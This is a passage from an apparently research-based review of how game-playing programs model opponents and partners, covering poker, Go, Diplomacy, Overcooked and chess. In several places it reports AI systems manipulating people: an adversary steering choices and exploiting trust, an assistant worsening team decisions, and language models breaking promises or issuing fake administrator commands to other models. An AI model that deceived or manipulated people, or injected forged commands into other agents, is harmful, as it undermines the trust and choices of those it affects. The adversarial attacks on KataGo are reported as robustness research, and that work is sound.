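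A program trained on another model's games might do as well on that model as the original program did on Llama 3.1-8B, but nobody has tested this. The study also measured only how well an observer can name a character's motive or beliefs. A program that confuses neutral good with lawful neutral could still be good at predicting a character's next action, since characters of the two types often do the same thing.

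### Steering people with a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested an artificial agent against people. They first trained a small recurrent network on records of people's choices until it could imitate them. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by trial and error against this network, rewarding the adversary whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they used the adversary on new people.

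In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. The imitation of human players was built from the records of 484 people. When the adversary played 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time, although the equal number of rewards would suggest 50%.

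In simulations, the adversary mostly placed the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them. It placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. One simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after each such attempt.

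Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of what each option is worth. Comparing the two adversaries isolates the effect of experience fairly well, because they had the same goal and the same kind of training but trained against different players. Against the imitation of people, the adversary trained on it got the target chosen 76.4% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners 58.1%. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on them got the target chosen 73.4% of the time, and the other one 55.2%.

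The Q-learners were about as easy to steer as the people (73.4% against 70%), even though people have far more complex goals. Very little of what a person cares about affects which square they click. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later studied this kind of steering using imitations with only four hidden units, a size their selection procedure chose in all 25 runs. A very small model can therefore be enough to predict a person in a narrow task.

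In a second task, the adversary increased people's errors without seeing any of their responses. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary chose the order of the shapes and put more of the rare ones towards the end, when people tend to make more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

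The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary could return part of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another, the fair adversary, to equalize the two players' total earnings. The earnings-maximizing adversary repaid generously at the start to win people's trust, then cut its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. It earned more than the fair adversary or a program that chose at random. The fair adversary left the smallest gap between the players' earnings.

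Both goals take one line to state, and the same imitation of people worked for both. A simple goal evidently doesn't stop a program from learning to predict people if it has suitable records and a reason to use them. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant also learned how people's trust in their teammates changes, and used that knowledge to make a team's decisions worse.

Dezfouli and colleagues didn't measure how well people predicted the adversary, so their results cover only how well the adversary modeled people. People also had little reason to study the adversary, since the basic payment was 40 cents.

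### Which explanations these designs separate

Deeper modelling takes more compute, so depth and compute are hard to separate. By de Weerd and colleagues' formulas, a zero-order agent in rock-paper-scissors calculates one best response before each move, a first-order agent two, a second-order agent four and a third-order agent eight. The number doubles because each new order keeps the previous order's reasoning and repeats it from the opponent's side.

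Compute can't be all that matters in this game. A faster processor wouldn't help a zero-order agent, because it has nothing else to calculate, and going from second-order to third-order reasoning doubles the work for very little gain. Extra compute helps only if the agent's model can represent the opponent's reasoning. In chess, by contrast, a program can nearly always improve by searching further with the model it already has.

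The evidence on experience is more direct. Dezfouli's adversaries did much worse against players unlike those they had trained on, and so did the programs that inferred motives and beliefs. The social training explanation predicts this, but the same effect appears with experience of Q-learners and of Llama. Experience seems to help when it is with the kind of agent one will face, whether or not that agent is a person.

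None of these experiments isolates the effect of goal complexity. One way to do so would be to train two copies of the same agent in the same world, one to collect red objects and the other to follow a list of 20 weighted preferences. Both goals would have to take the same number of steps and affect behaviour equally often. Each agent would then have the same amount of time to watch the other and predict its next move.

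## Poker and Go programs that win without modelling people

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned from records of hundreds of people how to steer others. Two poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, beat professionals without any records of human play, using methods for finding equilibrium strategies.

### How a program learns to bluff

The main method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program repeatedly plays a game against itself. After each round it works out, for every decision, how much more each option would have earned than the mix of options it actually used. This difference is the option's regret, and the program keeps a running total for each option. In the next round it picks options in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. If no total is positive, it picks at random, as in *No-Regret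 Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012).

A tiny poker game shows how this works. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob always gets a king. Ann can check or bet a second chip. If she checks, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second, in which case the higher card wins. Ann should always bet with the ace. With the queen, she can win only by bluffing, which means betting in the hope that Bob folds.

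The table follows Ann's decision with the queen when the program plays both sides.

| Round | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Average result of betting | Result of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 |

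In round 1 both play at random. A bluff wins Ann 1 chip if Bob folds and loses her 2 if he calls, so it loses 0.5 on average, while checking always loses 1. Ann does each half the time, so she loses 0.75 on average. Always bluffing would have been 0.25 better than that and always checking 0.25 worse, so in round 2 she always bluffs. But Bob has also learned from round 1, and now always calls. Checking would have saved Ann a chip in round 2, which raises its total from −0.25 to 0.75. Bluffing's total is still 0.25, so in round 3 she bluffs a quarter of the time.

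By round 4 Ann has stopped bluffing, so Bob loses money by calling. His regret about not folding builds up until he starts to fold in round 7, which makes bluffing worthwhile again. They keep adjusting to each other like this, but their average play over all the rounds settles to Ann bluffing with one queen in three and Bob calling two bets in three. At that rate of bluffing, a bet costs Bob 1 chip on average whether he calls or folds, so Ann doesn't need to predict which he will do.

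"Counterfactual" means that CFR weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices lead to that decision. For Ann's queen the weight is always one half, so the table leaves it out. The weight matters for Bob because when Ann rarely bluffs, most of the bets he faces come from an ace.

*Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states a guarantee for this procedure in two-player zero-sum games. If neither side's average regret is more than some small amount, neither can gain more than twice that amount by abandoning its average strategy. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so Ann would come back to bluffing sooner. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers used CFR+ in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes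 are fixed.

CFR is a no-regret method, and Deng and colleagues showed that a strategic player can exploit some no-regret learners. But their method requires a learner that updates while playing against the exploiter. A poker program learns beforehand by playing against itself, then uses the fixed average strategy in real games.

### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, is far too large to solve this way. The two-player game has about 10^161 decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that first ran CFR on a simplified game that treats a bet of $101 like a bet of $100 and groups similar hands together. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, called the "blueprint". Once a hand reached the later betting rounds, Libratus solved a much more detailed version of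 the rest of the game.

This second step is difficult because the right play depends on which cards the opponent might hold. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint. This assumption is a model of the opponent, who can exploit it by playing differently. In three small versions of poker, Brown and Sandholm measured how much a worst-case opponent could win from programs that made the assumption. In one version, the assumption cut the loss from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), but in another it raised the loss from 41 to 397. Libratus instead searched for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. This method reduced the loss in all three versions.

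In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and finished ahead of each of them. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" it did not try to exploit its opponents, because doing so would have made it exploitable. It did use their most common opening bet sizes to find gaps in its blueprint strategy. Each night it calculated better replies to some of the sizes that the blueprint covered poorly, and these replies worked against any opponent.

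Pluribus played six-player poker, where the minimax guarantee doesn't hold. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate the problem with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller picks a different equilibrium and takes their place in it, the sellers probably won't be evenly spaced. A player can therefore follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly because the others chose different equilibria.

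Brown and Sandholm used CFR anyway and judged Pluribus by its results. One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands separately against five copies, which won 32 thousandths per hand. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and cost about $144 at the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, while Deep Blue had used 480 custom chips.

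Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. When it searched ahead, it assumed that each player might continue with the blueprint or with a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising, and it used these same four options for every opponent. It also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets revealed little about its actual hand.

The professionals, by contrast, could study Pluribus's habits, because everyone in the first experiment kept the same alias throughout. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that nobody found a weakness. But the 13 professionals shared only 10,000 hands, so each had limited opportunity to look for one.

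### Profiting from a model that may be wrong

An equilibrium player profits only from its opponents' mistakes. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) wanted to win more by modelling the opponent, without losing heavily if the model was wrong. They worked on two-player limit hold'em, with other poker programs as opponents. To build a model, they typically watched a program play 5 million hands and counted what it did in each type of situation. They then calculated a best response to the model.

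The best responses did very well against the programs they were designed to beat and badly against nearly all others. Two of the opponents, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did.

Johanson and colleagues' solution, the restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game. In each hand, the opponent must play as the model predicts with probability p, and can otherwise play any strategy. The result is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p, no other strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the modelled opponent.

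Against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, the restricted Nash response with p at 75% is to play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. This gains about 0.17 a round against that player and risks at most 0.33, which is twice the gain. Adding paper to equilibrium play risks four times the gain. Leaving out scissors is therefore worthwhile at more than 67% confidence in the model, while adding paper requires more than 80%.

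The table gives some of the poker results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The averages cover eight opponents, including the modelled one.

| Modelled opponent | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted Nash response: against it | Restricted Nash response: average | Equilibrium program: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
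| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. The restricted Nash responses did about as well overall and won far more from the opponents they modelled. Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched among four of these responses during a match. It won more from two unfamiliar programs than the equilibrium program did, so models of some opponents can help against others.

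Such models are hard to use on people because they need so much data. The best responses needed at least a million observed hands, far more than Libratus or Pluribus played against professionals. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling later adapted the approach to incomplete information about the opponent. Brown and Sandholm still judged in 2019 that, outside small games, existing methods needed too many examples to compete with people at exploiting opponents.

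### A Go program with a blind spot

Brown and Sandholm mention that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after gaining experience against them. They suggest this happened because the training methods, unlike CFR, did not guarantee equilibrium play. The strongest Go programs, which learn by self-play, also lack this guarantee.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way KataGo does. The adversary searched in a similar way, but used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position but didn't use its internal workings.

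Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The adversary won more often when it predicted KataGo's replies more accurately. Against a KataGo that examined 8 positions per move, it won 15% of games when its predictions ignored this search and 88% when it simulated the search.

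Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick and trained a second adversary, with about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training used. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search, and 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 36 games out of 50. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it.

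One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. In the adversary's games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often only one move before.

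Someone who knows about the ring can't predict most of KataGo's moves, just as Yudkowsky's observer couldn't predict Deep Blue's. But they can correctly predict that KataGo will lose, even when KataGo's own evaluation is wrong. The loss is predictable because KataGo's error is systematic. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network estimates a group's safety by passing counts of adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This would work in over 99.9% of cases but could count the same points repeatedly when the stones form a ring.

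### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them:

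- **More training on ring positions.** A new ring attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns to improve.** The final KataGo could beat almost everything it had trained against. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of that KataGo's compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It managed only 4% at 4,096, while the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% at 65,536.
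- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. An adversary beat it in 78% of games.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little effort. But KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had seen, not the general idea, which people pick up easily. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits may never have a reason to explore positions that both misjudge. The researchers suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, but didn't test this.

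In other games too, an agent's strength against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), a study of a digital card game, agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a program trained to exploit them. That figure comes from a single training run for each defence.

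Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, was still talking about the flaw in 2026. He said in a livestream that a person could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that the program passively follows until it is worn down, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Ke said that researchers had first done this using very weak programs, which fits Wang and colleagues' adversary. But he was describing the trick in general and did not show it working against a current version of KataGo.

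People still find it very hard to beat KataGo in an ordinary contest. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, in the newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), reports that Shin trains with AI for more than ten hours a day and chooses its recommended move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%. Even so, KataGo's third move overturned his preparation for the first game. For the second, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

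### Why the weaker player predicted better

KataGo and its adversary had the same simple goal, to win at Go. But the adversary had a far better model of KataGo than KataGo had of the adversary, so a difference in goal complexity can't explain that gap.

The adversary also had less compute than KataGo. It trained with a fraction as much and examined 600 positions per move, and examining more didn't help it. It did benefit from all of KataGo's training, because it ran KataGo's network. Pelrine couldn't run the network during games and still won. Searching further is of limited use to a program that misjudges the positions it reaches, and giving KataGo thousands of times more search lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

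Experience is the best explanation of the three. The adversary had trained on games against KataGo, while KataGo had trained only against itself. The adversary's advantage was quite specific to KataGo. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although people later beat both with the same kind of attack. The adversary's training was social only in the broad sense of learning from other agents, since it needed no experience of people.

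The poker matches are weaker evidence about prediction. Libratus and Pluribus, which each had one simple goal and no experience of people, beat experts who had spent years studying other players, and Pluribus did so with little compute. But nobody measured how well the programs and the experts predicted each other's next bets. An experimenter could do this by pausing the game before each bet and recording a forecast from each side.

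## Diplomacy, shared kitchens and human-like chess

Libratus and KataGo learned by playing themselves. In two-player zero-sum games, this usually works well against people too. It works less well when players need each other's help, because players who learned separately may expect different things from a partner.

### Why self-play falls short in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and a player wins by holding 18 centres. Everyone writes down orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, and players need allies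 to expand. They negotiate in private between turns, but their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, also called Gunboat, players can communicate only through their moves.

Suppose France and Germany each have a unit next to a province that Austria holds. To take it, one must attack and the other must support that attack. If both attack, or both support, Austria keeps the province. France attacking with German support is one equilibrium, and Germany attacking with French support is another. Now suppose people have settled on France attacking, while a program that learned from self-play has settled on Germany attacking. When the program plays Germany with a human playing France, both attack and both fail, although each strategy works among players who share it.

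This problem arises in Brown and Sandholm's example of lemonade sellers, but not in two-player zero-sum games. It seems to have done Pluribus little harm, probably because poker players have little to gain from cooperating.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a few dozen candidates and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then looks one turn ahead and approximates an equilibrium among the candidates, using the same regret rule as the poker programs.

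The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the much harder side. After an adjustment for luck, its average score was 78%. Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses, and a program trained to exploit them scored at least 85% against it.

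The results were different in the seven-player version. If nobody reaches 18 centres, the survivors share one point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts, so three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues had one program play against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "hybrid" in the table learned first from human games and then improved by self-play, but kept using its human-trained network to propose moves during training.

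| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Hybrid | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

DORA does slightly worse than average among the human-like programs, but SearchBot does far worse among DORAs, so DORA isn't simply a weak player. The two DORAs in the last row had the same goal and training method but different random starting points. Each did badly among copies of the other, which suggests they had settled on different conventions.

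### Planning that stays close to human play

An alternative is to train a network on human games to predict how likely a person is to choose each action, but programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they learned from. Ordinary self-play can start from such a network, but the program's play then drifts away from human play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built on a method by Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues that pulls planning towards human play. The program chooses each action with a probability proportional to

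(human probability of the action) × exp(value / λ)

An action's value is the average result the program predicts for it. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how closely the program follows human play. For example, suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the moves have values of 0 and 1 respectively.

| λ | Weight of the usual move | Weight of the better move | Chance of choosing the better move |
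|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2,203 | 99.96% |

The program copies people when λ is large and nearly always takes the better move when λ is small. A move that people never make has a weight of zero at any λ.

The exponential arises because the program maximises its average value minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that measures how far its probabilities are from the human ones. At λ = 1, copying people exactly gives an average value of 0.10 with no penalty. Always choosing the better move gives a value of 1 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −1.30. Choosing it 23% of the time gives a value of 0.23 and a penalty of 0.07, for a total of 0.16, which is the highest possible.

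In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so the program repeats the calculation many times. In each round, every simulated player uses the rule above to pick an action, based on how well each action would have done against the others' choices so far. The program considers up to 30 likely actions per player and looks one turn ahead.

Bakhtin and colleagues added a random draw of each simulated player's λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so that the calculation covers both people who play by habit and people who look hard for the best move. They also had the program choose its own action with λ = 0.0001. Its calculation therefore treats other players as playing more like typical people than it does, and as unaware of this difference. Values are shares of the game between 0 and 1, and at λ = 0.0001 a gain of 0.001 is enough to make the program choose the less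 usual move in the example more than 99.9% of the time. On the first turn it uses λ = 0.01, which gives it more varied and human-like openings.

Second, they used the same planning during self-play. The program could then learn what a position is worth when the other players are strong but still play roughly as people do.

### The tournament

The resulting program, Diplodocus, came in two versions, High and Low, trained with different ranges of λ. Bakhtin and colleagues entered both in a 200-game no-press tournament, along with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to maximise its score against six players that only imitated people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

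| Program | Games | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among the 43 players with at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks use a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and the power each player was given. Only two people had higher average scores than Diplodocus, and they had played three games in total. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or BRBot. But in a separate test among programs, with much smaller margins of error, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

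Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot performed worse because it relied too much on its model. The imitation network blunders more often than people do, so a program that trains only against it learns strategies that depend on those blunders. Johanson and colleagues' best responses had a similar problem in poker.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with, though one of them thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak. One expert observed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, and that it didn't account for people's vindictiveness. BRBot tried to signal friendship to everyone at once, so its signals carried no information. The same expert preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner partly because they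 could easily predict what would make it change alliances, but added that this might make it exploitable.

The researchers also tested prediction directly, measuring how often each program's most likely order matched the person's choice in about 630 human games held out of the imitation network's training. DORA and a program that had started from human games both moved away from human play as they trained. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while continuing to predict people well. Starting from human data was therefore not enough, because ordinary self-play gradually undid its effect.

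Human players can also move towards a program's conventions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a Diplomacy player on a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early. Gunboat players would often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus used such all-in moves to propose the alliance it preferred. The player found the full opening too committal but has since adopted a milder version.

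### Cicero's tactics and its talk

Meta's Cicero (2022) plays the full game of Diplomacy, including conversation. It plans its moves with a method related to Diplodocus's, and a language model writes messages to fit the plan. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. We can't tell from this result how much of its success was due to conversation.

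Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary English, structured statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, and the plausible range included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

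This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need conversation to play well against itself, but weaker evidence about games with people. Copies of Cicero share conventions, so they may have little to tell each other, whereas a person might need a message to understand what Cicero intends.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its advantage depended on the power it played. It finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, but with 4.1 as Italy, where people averaged 3.9.

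To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its internal record. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's original plan.

| Who tries to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
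| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People were also poor judges of Cicero's honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet according to the researchers' software, Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5%. Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged in a check were real, so the exact rates are doubtful.

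People may have been suspicious because they knew that programs were playing, and by the end they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Cicero still won most of the games, so it didn't need to persuade people or be understood by them to win.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

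Cicero was trained on human Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the full game without such training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and the smallest models scored around 30.

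This score measures several skills at once. The game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models often left units idle. With more aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. The change of prompt is very unlikely to have improved its model of the other players that much.

Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to check whether four of the models kept their promises. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They were most reliable when they promised to stay neutral, but broke 66–76% of their promises to support another unit. The researchers treat these broken promises as betrayals, but the models often got support orders wrong, so some may have been mistakes.

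In another test, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and fake commands from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time. Faking a command requires only knowledge of a weakness in how language models follow instructions, not an understanding of the other player's goals in the game.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) separates the skills better. It first tests whether a model can handle the rules by having it play against passive powers without negotiation, then adds other language-model players.

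A 2026 study, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models could predict the next board after one player's orders were changed. Models with extra training on the task did much better when they were also told the other players' orders, so much of their difficulty came from not knowing what the others would do. Models given only instructions showed no comparable gain, probably because they struggled to work out the result of a set of orders even when they knew all of them.

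Training on more human data makes a model talk more like a human player. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had language models write replies in 1,000 negotiations from real games. They compared the models' use of eight tactics, such as compliments, apologies and discussing moves, with that of the human players. The model least like the human players was a small one trained to imitate a larger model's step-by-step reasoning. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining ground made all the models more like the human players. Li and colleagues did not test whether this training also helped the models win or predict anyone's moves.

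### A shared kitchen

Unlike Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with betrayal, the video game Overcooked needs only cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both cooks get the same reward for each soup.

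Some programs trained by self-play or in a population of other programs, while others trained with a partner that imitated people. The programs trained without human data did very well with programs like themselves but much worse with a simulated person. Real people also scored higher with the programs trained on human data, apparently because those programs adapted to what the person was doing.

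A program can safely prepare for a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but expecting a perfect partner in a shared kitchen can leave it worse off than working alone. Suppose a cook can make 4 soups alone or rely on a partner to pass onions across a counter. The second plan makes 10 soups if the partner cooperates and none otherwise. A program trained with copies of itself learns that the partner always passes the onions, so it chooses the second plan. If people pass them only 30% of the time, that plan makes 3 soups on average, one fewer than working alone.

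Carroll and colleagues also tested programs that planned ahead. A human model helped these programs only when it was an exact model of their partner.

### Chess programs that predict people

Chess engines look for the best move, which people often miss, so a stronger engine isn't necessarily better at predicting people. Maia, released in 2020, was built to predict the move a person would make, mistakes included. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes it as a set of nine networks, each trained on games by people at a different skill level. Chess positions have more than 30 legal moves on average, and Maia picks the one the person played over half the time, more often than other chess engines do, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024).

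Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how researchers can change only the rating, keeping the position and network fixed, to see what the program predicts for a weaker or stronger player. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves and moves made in time trouble.

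| Program | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Allie is another program trained on human games. Searching ahead improved its predictions by only 0.2 percentage points, although search makes chess engines very strong. Making Maia-3 about 16 times larger added 1.7 points. Including the previous seven positions in the input also helped substantially, perhaps because earlier moves reveal a player's plans, but including 31 added nothing more.

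Predicting a particular person takes more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one player's games improved the original Maia's predictions of that player by 4–5 points, but needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the predictions often got worse. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from what the program has already learned about similar players and needs only about 20 games. Go has a counterpart to Maia, a version of KataGo's network trained to imitate people of different strengths and from different periods.

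### Separating experience from compute and goals

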